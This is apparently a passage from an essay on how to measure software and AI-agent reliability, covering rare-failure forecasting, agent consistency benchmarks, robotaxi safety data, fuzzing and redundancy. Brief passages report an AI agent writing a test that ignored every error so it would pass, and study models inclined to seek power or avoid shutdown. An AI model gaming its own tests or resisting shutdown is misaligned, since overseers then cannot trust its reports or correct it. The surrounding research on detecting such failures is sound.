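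Model updates are probably the most awkward problem in testing AI agents. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials starts again with each new version. The retailer needs only three days of traffic to show a failure rate below one in 10,000, but a limit of one in ten million would take more than eight years, and no AI company keeps the same model in service that long. Simulated trials can make up the difference, subject to the doubts about simulators.

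Someone also has to notice the failures and record them properly. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a driverless car's safety monitor, which can brake for no reason or miss a real danger. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. A log that lists only four failures doesn't show how many were dangerous, and they found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when they try to be cautious. When the monitor does brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct it in simulation.

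Finally, a failure rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Suppose one change in a million deletes records worth $10 million. This costs the retailer an average of $10 per change, or $100,000 a day, which is probably more than the agent saves. Yet there is a 97% chance that the failure would never appear in 30,000 trials. For harm this rare and expensive, the retailer would do better to make the deletion impossible or reversible than to keep testing.

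### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

The 3/n bound uses only whether each trial failed. Testers can learn more from a language model because the same request can produce a different answer each time. A request that went well once may still fail one time in 500, which testers can discover by repeating it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting method on this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate each request's probability p of producing the bad behaviour, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities. Extreme value theory suggests that −ln p for the worst request should shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

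For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a failure probability p of one in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 1,000. The tenfold increase in requests has reduced −ln p from 9.2 to 6.9, which multiplies it by 0.75. If the next three tenfold increases do the same, the forecast is that the worst of a million requests should fail about 5 percent of the time. The testers would have reason to worry even though all 1,000 of their trials may have succeeded.

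In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. They also tested a setting closer to the accident case, with no attackers, where developers' ordinary instructions might make a model more inclined to seek power or avoid shutdown. Their forecast of the worst case was off by an average of 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. But the questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

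A forecast within a factor of ten is useful to someone deciding whether to release a model, but it is weaker than a bound. In the chemical and biological tests, about a third of the worst-case forecasts were too low. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that requests in real use would come from the same distribution as those in the test. If a different kind of failure becomes dominant beyond the tested range, the forecast will miss it. The method also needs a good estimate of each request's failure probability, which takes a lot of computation when an agent needs many steps to finish a job. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, proposes estimating these probabilities more directly by sampling the model's internal activity instead of its text. Those estimates could feed into the forecasts.

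### How consistent are AI agents?

Recent measurements suggest that most agents are still far below the highest reliability that testing can demonstrate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models under ordinary variation and incidental faults, with no attacker, and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures, outcome consistency, gives each task a score of (2q − 1)², where q is how often the agent succeeds at it. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They keep safety violations out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic damage the rest of the time would look good on average.

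Other researchers compare how often an agent passes a task on a single run with how often it passes on all of several runs. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) does this for auditing tasks and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) for business workflows. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) instead looks for the minimum reliability one can count on from a language model.

| Benchmark | Model | Runs per task | Passed on a single run | Passed on every run |
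|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 13% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4 | 93.4% | 91.5% |

Opus 5.5 passed all eight runs on 44 percent of the auditing tasks. If it had the same 69 percent chance of passing every task, and the runs were independent, that figure would be only 5 percent, so its failures cluster on particular tasks. Testing a new task is therefore usually more informative than rerunning an old one. Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 business tasks on all 20 runs, but 20 clean runs of a single task are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent on that task.

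Requiring an agent to succeed on every run sometimes lowers its score only slightly. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), where agents carry out long chains of dependent calls to other software, the best models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when they had to succeed on all five runs instead of one, while one small model's score fell by 26. The most capable agent also isn't always the most consistent. On the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but it earned full credit on all five runs for only 9 tasks, compared with 15 for GPT-6 Astra.

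Most of these benchmarks are deliberately hard, and most of the failures in them are unfinished or wrong work that does no lasting damage, so their failure rates are not estimates of the retailer's harm rate. But where agents fail in several percent of runs or more, a few hundred trials are enough to show it and to identify what to fix first, without a theory of one-in-a-billion events.

### Driverless cars on the road

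Driverless cars provide the best data for comparing the two approaches, because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles and researchers have written formal safety rules for them.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. This follows from the rule that after n miles without a death, the 95 percent upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles. To show a 20 percent improvement on human drivers, with deaths occurring at the expected rate, the fleet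 would have to drive about five billion miles, which would take more than 220 years.

Zhao and colleagues applied their Bayesian method to the same question. Someone who was already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers would need to see 69 million miles without a death, while someone who was only 10 percent confident would need 476 million.

Robotaxis have since driven the miles while carrying paying customers. Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, says its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. EVwire gives the difference as 45 crashes, which implies that human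 drivers would have had about 48 and Waymo's cars had about 3. With so few crashes, luck might account for part of the gap. But even if Waymo's count were about 7.8, the 95 percent upper limit for a count of 3, it would still be 84 percent lower than the human count, provided the estimate for human drivers is right.

These are Waymo's own figures, but outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a difference in the same direction. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS reported the findings in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

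Serious injuries are common enough to show a clear difference between Waymo and human drivers much sooner than deaths can. Even if nobody had died in those 220.6 million miles, the upper limit would be 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. EVwire reports that Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so the fleet probably passed 275 million miles in July. Kalra and Paddock were right that a company couldn't collect this evidence before putting its cars on the road, and Waymo collected it by carrying passengers.

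The RAND calculation also assumes that the car never changes, but Waymo updates its software. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles a new version would need. Suppose the first version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim. The new version needs another 19 million miles if engineers are 99 percent sure that it is no worse, and 170 million if they are 80 percent sure. The same figures apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

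Waymo's 2026 recalls involved road situations that the average crash rate reveals very little about. In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*). In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Cars had again entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hale (2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*) counts 11 entries into closed lanes. Days before the November recall, California had barred the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

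Waymo said that nobody had crashed or been hurt in a closed lane, so these errors added nothing to its crash count. Its published comparison also uses human crash rates on surface streets, while the closed lanes were on freeways. The good crash record and the regulator's alarm can therefore both be justified, because the cars can be much safer than people on the streets they usually drive and still have a dangerous weakness in a situation they rarely encounter.

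### Mobileye's formal rules

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They expected the public to demand that self-driving cars cause about a thousandth as many deaths as human drivers, or one per billion hours of driving. A company would have to drive some 30 billion miles to demonstrate that rate, and start again after each software update. The researchers proposed instead to prove that the car's driving decisions are safe.

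The rules put common sense into mathematical form. A car must keep a safe distance from the one in front, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where it can't see well, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The safe following distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst: the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the rear car goes on accelerating at a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at only b. At 30 metres per second for both cars, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 39 metres.

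The proof works step by step in time. As long as the gap is larger than d, the rear car may drive as it likes. Once the gap shrinks to d, it must brake at b or harder, and the formula guarantees that it stops before it reaches the car in front. Using similar arguments for the other rules, the Mobileye researchers showed that there would be no collisions if everyone on the road followed all the rules. If only the driverless car follows them, other drivers may still hit it, but it won't cause a crash itself. This holds for every combination of speeds and distances, including those never encountered in testing, and proving it requires no test driving.

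But the result depends on the numbers in the formula. If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 79 metres, and a car that keeps 39 metres could crash even though it has obeyed the rule. Engineers can choose more cautious numbers, but that means larger gaps, which other drivers will cut into.

RSS also assumes that the car correctly measures the position and speed of everything around it. The Mobileye researchers left perception errors to statistical testing. To shorten the tests, they proposed using several sensing systems that fail almost independently, so that each would need roughly 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion. Butler and Finelli had already objected to this kind of shortcut in 1993. To show that two systems fail together rarely enough, they argued, testers must look for joint failures directly, which takes about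 as long as testing the combined system.

Formal rules about distance would not have prevented the incidents behind Waymo's recalls, because a car can keep a safe distance from everything around it while driving down a closed lane. Engineers could easily add a rule against entering closed lanes and prove that the car's planning software obeys it, but the June recall concerned software that failed to recognise the closures. They would still have to measure how often the car recognises cones and barriers. To show that it misses fewer than one closure in 10,000, they would need to test it on 30,000 varied and realistic closures without a miss.

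## What do property-based testing and fuzzing find, and what do they miss?

Property-based testing and fuzzing automatically generate large numbers of inputs that users rarely produce. Testers usually find more faults with these than with common inputs, because a program that people already use handles most common inputs correctly. To measure a failure rate, however, they need inputs drawn the way real use draws them. Which faults the two methods miss depends largely on how they generate inputs and on whether the oracle can detect a wrong result.

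### Testing a compressor

Suppose a programmer writes a simple compressor for text made of letters. It replaces each run of the same letter with the run's length followed by the letter, so "aaab" becomes "3a1b". A decompressor rebuilds the text by reading the result two characters at a time, a digit and then a letter. Decompressing a compressed text should always return the original. Programmers call this a round-trip property.

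A property-based test also needs a generator. The obvious one strings together 20 random letters. With this generator the test passes all 100 times, and it would almost certainly pass a billion times. A different generator picks three random letters and repeats each one between 1 and 20 times. Now the test fails almost immediately, perhaps on a text of three k's, fourteen q's and two x's. The compressor turns this text into "3k14q2x", and the decompressor, which reads only one digit for each count, treats "14" as one copy of the character "4".

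The testing library then shrinks the counterexample by deleting parts of the text or replacing letters with simpler ones. It reruns the test after each change and keeps the change if the test still fails. It ends up with ten a's. The test passes with nine, so the programmer can see that the failure starts when a run's length has two digits.

The property was the same for both generators, but 20 random letters contain a run of ten only about once in 500 billion tries, while the generator that repeats letters produces such a run in nine texts out of ten.

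A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the property without compressing anything. So would a pair that agreed on the wrong file format, which no other program could read. The programmer could add properties requiring that ten thousand a's compress to a few characters and that files from another compressor decompress correctly. Each added property is a small piece of specification that someone proving the compressor correct would also have to write.

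AI agents often choose poor generators and properties. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Dan Luu had agents implement Zstd, a widely used compression format, and scored the results on hidden tests. He tried 26 prompts, such as "Use property-based testing", with about 80 runs each. No instruction helped dramatically, and agents given no extra instruction scored well above average. When he asked for property-based testing, the agents tended to generate random data that the program rejected as invalid, or to check something trivial. Some tested a feature that handles four streams of data by feeding it four identical streams, so their tests couldn't detect whether the program mixed them up. When he asked for formal methods, the agents mostly proved irrelevant properties.

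### Reaching a four-byte trigger

Suppose a program crashes whenever its input begins with the four bytes "BUG!". A byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that tries random bytes will need 256⁴ attempts on average, or about 4.3 billion. At 1,000 attempts a second, that takes about 50 days.

A coverage-guided fuzzer can do it in seconds if the program checks the bytes one after another. The tester gives the fuzzer a starting input, called a seed, such as "AAAA". The fuzzer then repeatedly changes one random byte of a saved input to a random value, runs the program, and saves the new input if it reached new code.

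A mutation must pick the right position out of four and the right value out of 256, so it turns "AAAA" into "BAAA" about once in 1,024 tries. "BAAA" passes the first comparison and reaches the code for the second, so the fuzzer saves it. The fuzzer then needs another 1,024 tries, on average, to reach "BUAA". If it always mutated the newest input, it would find the crash after about 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tries. If it divides its tries equally among the saved inputs, it needs about 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240, which takes about ten seconds. The fuzzer can guess each byte separately because the program's behaviour changes when one of them is right.

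If the program compares all four bytes in a single operation, "BUGA" runs the same code as "AAAA", so the fuzzer can't detect that "BUGA" is closer to a match. Some fuzzers therefore split long comparisons into single bytes, and testers can supply a dictionary of words the program is likely to check for. Neither technique helps when a bug depends on a value that doesn't affect which code runs. For example, an invoicing program that wrongly rounds amounts above 10,000 euros may run the same code for every amount.

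### The oracle problem

A fuzzer can treat a crash as a failure without a description of what the program should do. Hellerstein's *No Room for Bugs* (2026) calls rules that every program should follow universal properties, and rules for one program, such as that each voter can vote only once, arbitrary properties. A fuzzer that detects only crashes can't check arbitrary properties. Most bugs in most programs don't cause crashes, according to a lecture on software testing from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The difficulty of telling whether a result is right when nothing has crashed is called the oracle problem.

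An old version of a popular text-search library, given a pattern that matched the whole of "zabb", returned only the final "b". It didn't crash, and one programmer's fuzzer missed the bug because it had no oracle to check the output. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) describes writing a small fuzzer that found this bug and another one. He recommends comparing a fast algorithm's output with that of a slow, simple version that is easier to get right. He admits that his success is weak evidence, since he knew which bug he was looking for. When a fuzzer misses a bug, he advises improving the fuzzer until it finds the bug, and only then fixing the program.

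Alastair Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years before he turned to fuzzing. His largest verification project was GPUVerify, a tool for proving that programs for graphics chips contain no data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location at once and at least one writes to it. The tool handled most of the programs his group tried, but its automated reasoning was unpredictable. When it failed to find a proof, it gave the user a warning that looked just like a report of a real bug.

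People also kept asking Donaldson whether they could trust the compilers that translate such programs for the chip. An undergraduate in his group built a tool that generated random programs and compared how different compilers handled them, and it found more than 50 compiler bugs. Fuzzing won Donaldson over because it raised no false alarms and developers fixed the bugs it found. He could also use it on software with millions of lines of code, far more than he could prove anything about.

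He next tested compilers for shaders, the programs that draw images on a graphics chip. The rules for shader languages deliberately leave some freedom in rounding, so a shader can correctly produce slightly different images on different chips, and there was no single correct image to test against. Donaldson's group instead rewrote a shader in ways that shouldn't change its meaning and ran both versions on the same device. If the two images clearly differed, the compiler had a bug. The group found bugs in every combination of chip and driver it tested. In 2018, Google bought the company that grew out of the project.

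This approach, called metamorphic testing, checks the relation between two results when nobody knows what either should be. Donaldson describes a similar test for databases. The online retailer could query its database for all orders, and then separately for orders above 100 euros, orders not above 100 euros, and orders with no recorded amount. The three shorter lists together must contain exactly the orders on the full list. If they don't, the database software has a bug.

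Donaldson calls such relations partial specifications, and thinks finding them takes the same kind of reasoning as formal methods. The shader test, for example, depends on an argument that the rewriting preserves the shader's meaning, which is in effect a small theorem about the language. A tester who has found a good relation has therefore done part of the work of a proof. The rest is proving that the relation holds for every input, which can be an enormous task for a compiler.

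He also has doubts about fuzzing, because the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how bad the software was as on how good the fuzzer is, and finding none doesn't guarantee that there are none. He has recently returned to large proofs because he found that AI models from late 2025 onwards were much better at writing them. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds his new project, which aims to verify the software that serves language models. But he warns that a proof checker can't catch a mistake in the specification, so he considers it more important than before to test specifications, including by fuzzing.

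Different oracles catch different bugs, so it helps to combine them. Yang, Inani and colleagues (2026), in *SAFuzz*, had a language model solve 96 programming problems, each from 12 different prompts, half of which deliberately encouraged mistakes. Their fuzzer looked for crashes, programs that ran too long, signs of numbers too large for their storage, and different answers to the same input. Adding AI-written tests with expected answers raised the share of bugs caught from 67.3 to 79.5 percent. The expected answers were unreliable, because an average of 21 percent of these tests per problem were invalid.

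### An agent that looks for properties

Many programmers don't use property-based testing because they find it hard to think of good properties. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave that job to an AI agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*. Hatfield-Dodds, the Hypothesis maintainer who criticized the claims for formal verification, was one of the researchers. The agent reads Python code and its documentation, looks for properties the code is supposed to have, and writes Hypothesis tests for them. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the fault is in the code or the test, then writes a bug report or corrects the test.

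The researchers ran the agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. It wrote 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56. Two of the researchers judged 50 reports, chosen at random after excluding the fifth that an AI grader had scored lowest. They accepted 56 percent as real bugs (95 percent confidence interval, 42 to 70 percent) and considered 32 percent worth reporting. The cost was about $10 per real bug, or $17 per bug worth reporting, before counting the reviewers' time.

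One of the bugs was in NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative numbers. In another package, the agent checked whether the pieces returned by a function that splits a table could be put back together. They couldn't, because the function returned the first piece every time. Both properties are simple, and once someone has stated them, a computer can easily check them on thousands of inputs.

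People can also disagree about what counts as a bug. Before the two reviewers discussed their verdicts, their agreement was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In one case the agent tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and found that it sometimes didn't for the older Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because a date can be a Sunday in the Julian calendar and a different weekday when Python reads it as a modern date. The property was sensible, but the function was never meant to have it. An attempt to prove the property would have failed for the same reason, and someone would still have had to ask the maintainers what they intended.

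In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz and colleagues describe a later round in which they paid three experts to review the most serious reports. They dropped any report that even one expert was unsure about. The review took an average of one hour per bug, and at that rate it costs far more than the search. They also mention a test that passed only because the agent had written it to ignore every error. The agent found the flaw when it reviewed its own work, and the corrected test exposed a real bug.

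### Ten Linux utilities

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) uses fuzzing to compare AI-written programs with human-written ones. Barton Miller, who helped introduce fuzzing in 1990, and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin had Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten standard Linux utilities from their manuals. The AI agents couldn't look at the original code or run the original programs, though the model may have seen some of that code in training. The researchers also barred the agents from fuzzing their own programs, to keep the comparison fair.

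The researchers fuzzed both versions of each utility in two ways. One used 4,280 random inputs, some as large as 100 megabytes, with randomly chosen options. The other used AFL++, a coverage-guided fuzzer, for up to several days at a time. They counted only crashes and hangs as failures, and traced each failure to a specific bug.

| Utility | What it does | Failures, human-written | Failures, AI-written |
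|---|---|---|---|
| cat | prints files | 0 | 0 |
| dash | runs typed commands | 2 | 0 |
| dc | calculates | 1 | 1 |
| grep | searches text | 1 | 1 |
| less | displays text by the page | 3 | 0 |
| make | builds software | 1 | 0 |
| ptx | makes an index | 2 | 2 |
| strings | finds text in binary files | 0 | 0 |
| tac | prints lines in reverse order | 2 | 0 |
| tnftp | transfers files | 7 | 1 |
| Total | | 19 | 5 |

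The purely random inputs exposed seven crashes that AFL++ missed, although three were in `less`, which AFL++ couldn't run. Three of the five failures in the AI-written versions came from libraries that the human-written versions also use, as did at least six of the 19 failures in the human-written versions.

Some of the AI's advantage came from better design. In make, a user can define shorthand terms that refer to other terms. The human-written version reports an error when a term refers directly to itself, but it can crash when the reference is indirect. The AI-written version limits how far it follows such references. The AI-written programs avoid other crashes by doing less. The AI-written dash rejects an odd combination of commands that crashes the original, because it doesn't support that combination. The AI-written tnftp avoids one crash by handling only plain ASCII characters at its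 prompt and silently discarding the rest. Counting crashes makes both look like improvements, even though tnftp users can't enter accented letters at the prompt.

The worst faults Shafique and colleagues found while building the programs didn't involve crashes. The AI-written `less` accepted eleven options that had no effect, although it passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests and went through four audits by other agents. The AI-written `make` passed all its own tests and more than 20 audit rounds, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software, and fixing it took about another week.

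Fuzzing that looks only for crashes and hangs can't detect an option that does nothing. The agents' tests could have detected one, but some of them checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option had any effect. A proof that the program accepts the option would have succeeded too. Realistic use exposed the gaps because a failed build is obvious, whatever the tests were meant to check.

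### Bugs that trigger no crash

Anthropic's earlier security research looked mainly for memory corruption, because a crash or a standard checking tool can confirm it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. The researchers tried four ways of finding these bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes two successful methods. The model either read the code and looked for flaws, or tried to prove informally that the code was correct and treated each place where the argument failed as a possible bug.

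The Rust compiler is supposed to reject any program written in the language's safe subset that would use memory after releasing it. Claude, Anthropic's model, tried to show that this guarantee holds and found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads released memory, and the fault behind it had been in the compiler for more than seven years. An ordinary fuzzer could easily miss this fault, because the compiler accepts the bad program without crashing, and the damage comes later, when someone runs the result.

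Claude also found more than 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside the operating system's core. Such flaws are especially useful to attackers, who can write a program to get past the check. Many of them would rarely affect honest programmers, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how many accidents they cause.

No proof checker verifies the informal proofs, so the code may still be wrong even when the model finds no bugs. But writing them requires the model to work out what the code is supposed to do, and it can then look for an input that breaks that rule. People can run that input to confirm the bug. Tests can also be a starting point for formal proofs, as in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which covers 123 open-source libraries.

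Fuzzers still find bugs that language models miss. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, and BigSleep is an AI agent that reads newly changed code and writes test cases for the bugs it suspects. Between April and September 2026, Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities that led to a fix and BigSleep found 45. The two sets overlapped by only about 25 percent. Comparing them this way tends to underestimate the overlap, which was roughly 60 percent in separate experiments on older vulnerabilities. At either figure, each system found many vulnerabilities that the other would have missed, so Groß recommends using both.

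### How likely is the next surprise?

When a fuzzer has run for a week and stopped finding bugs, the tester has to decide whether to continue. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) compares fuzzing to a biologist's search for new species. If many species in a survey turned up only once, the biologist has probably missed others, but if every species turned up many times, the next animal is unlikely to belong to a new one.

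For a program, the "species" are different behaviours, such as different paths through the code. Suppose that behaviour i appears with probability pᵢ on each input, and that each input shows one behaviour. The chance that n inputs all miss it and the next one shows it is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all behaviours gives the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input shows something new. The tester doesn't know any of the pᵢ. But the chance that behaviour i has appeared exactly once in n inputs is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all behaviours and dividing by n gives almost the same sum. The tester can therefore estimate the residual risk as

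f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate during their wartime work on codes.

If a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs and seen 40 behaviours exactly once, the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is about 4 in a million. At 1,000 inputs a second, the tester can expect a new behaviour about every four minutes, so it is probably worth continuing. If the rate falls to one a month, the money would probably be better spent on another generator or a better oracle.

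If a bug always shows up as a new behaviour, the chance that the next input reveals a new bug is at most the residual risk. When no input has caused a crash, the 3/n bound gives a tighter limit on the crash rate. For example, 10 million inputs without a crash limit the rate to 3 in 10 million. Böhme's estimate also covers behaviour that nobody has examined yet, including wrong behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. But it can't reveal a fault within a familiar behaviour, such as a wrong total on an invoice that goes through the usual code.

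The estimate also assumes that every input comes from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer changes the distribution each time it saves an input. It soon produces many variations of a newly found behaviour, so that behaviour no longer counts as seen only once, and the estimate can be too low.

Even a perfect estimate of residual risk applies only to inputs like those the fuzzer generates. For example, nearly every ZIP archive begins with the same four bytes. A fuzzer that feeds 10 million random files to a program that opens ZIP archives has only about a 0.2 percent chance of producing those bytes. The program rejects practically every file in the same way, so the estimated residual risk is close to zero. That estimate is correct for random files, but a real archive will run code that the fuzzer has never reached.

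The mismatch can also make a program look worse than it is in ordinary use. In the Wisconsin study, grep hung on search patterns with many consecutive plus signs. A pattern with 27 of them, which few people would type by accident, can require more than 100 gigabytes of memory. Keles (2026), in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, reports that he filed more than 500 bug reports in a month while working on testing tools, and began to wonder how much such bugs mattered if billions of people had never run into them. This doubt is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker who reads the bug reports can trigger the bugs deliberately.

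Engineers can avoid the mismatch by applying the estimate to records of real use. Suppose the retailer logs a million database changes by its agent and sorts them by the commands and tables they use. If 200 combinations appear only once, the next change has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a combination the agent has never tried. At 10,000 changes a day, that is about two new combinations a day, few enough for a person to check each one before it takes effect. This check would have caught the first attempt to delete a whole table, but it would miss a refund to the wrong customer, which uses the same commands and tables as a correct refund.

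## Does redundancy cancel out errors, or do the copies fail together?

Voting among agents can catch a refund to the wrong customer, which automatic checks easily miss. If two more agents handled the same request separately, they would probably name the right customer and outvote the agent that made the mistake. Voting needs no other oracle, because the agents check one another. Its value depends on how often they make the same mistake.

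### What a vote gains

Suppose three versions each fail on a share p of inputs, and one version's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The majority fails if exactly two versions fail or if all three do. There are three ways to pick the two that fail, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

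If p is 1 percent, this comes to about 0.03 percent, a 34-fold improvement on a single version.

Now suppose that a tenth of each version's failures happen on inputs where all three fail. Those inputs make up 0.1 percent of the total, and voting can't help with them. On the rest, each version fails about 0.9 percent of the time, so the vote fails on about 3 × 0.009², or 0.024 percent. The overall failure rate is then about 0.12 percent, so voting reduces failures 8-fold instead of 34-fold.

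| Versions voting | Failure rate if failures are independent | Failure rate if a tenth of failures are shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

If versions share a tenth of their failures, no number of them can improve on a single version by more than a factor of ten. Shared failures remove more of the benefit of redundancy when each version is already good. If the retailer's agent makes one harmful change every ten days, a vote among three such agents would let a harmful change through every 900 years if they failed independently, but every 100 days if they shared a tenth of their failures.

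These figures count every case where most versions fail. If the versions give different wrong answers, there is no majority, and the system can stop and ask a person. This safeguard doesn't work when the answer is yes or no, because two wrong versions always agree.

### Twenty-seven launch programs

Early supporters of N-version programming expected separately written programs to fail more or less independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it together. The program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs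 with a trusted 28th program's.

Six of the students' versions never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07 percent of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 127. Eight versions failed together on two of the cases. The shared failures involved versions from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

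One of the shared mistakes was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at an end. More than one student forgot the zero-degree case. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and attributed the mistake to an incomplete grasp of geometry.

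Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had helped develop N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They considered the process used by the experiment's student programmers casual, the problem too small and the testing too light. They also said that UCLA studies with stricter development rules had found very few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson answered their critics about five years after the first results, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates, although one of those studies may have used unusually hard test cases. The UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, but different faults, even in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA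 specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

The reply is convincing on the statistical question. But Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless, and their data show a large benefit. Groups of three versions failed on about 40 cases in a million on average, compared with 700 for single versions, a 17-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been about one in a million. The NASA programs improved 30-fold.

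These figures are averages, but an engineer has to rely on one particular group of three versions. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

### Hard inputs are hard for everyone

Two NASA researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, had already worked out why separate teams would fail together. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they consider all the programs that people might write for a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it. If two teams work separately, each in effect draws a program at random, so both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)².

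In use, nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance that both programs fail is the average of θ(X)² over the operational profile. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

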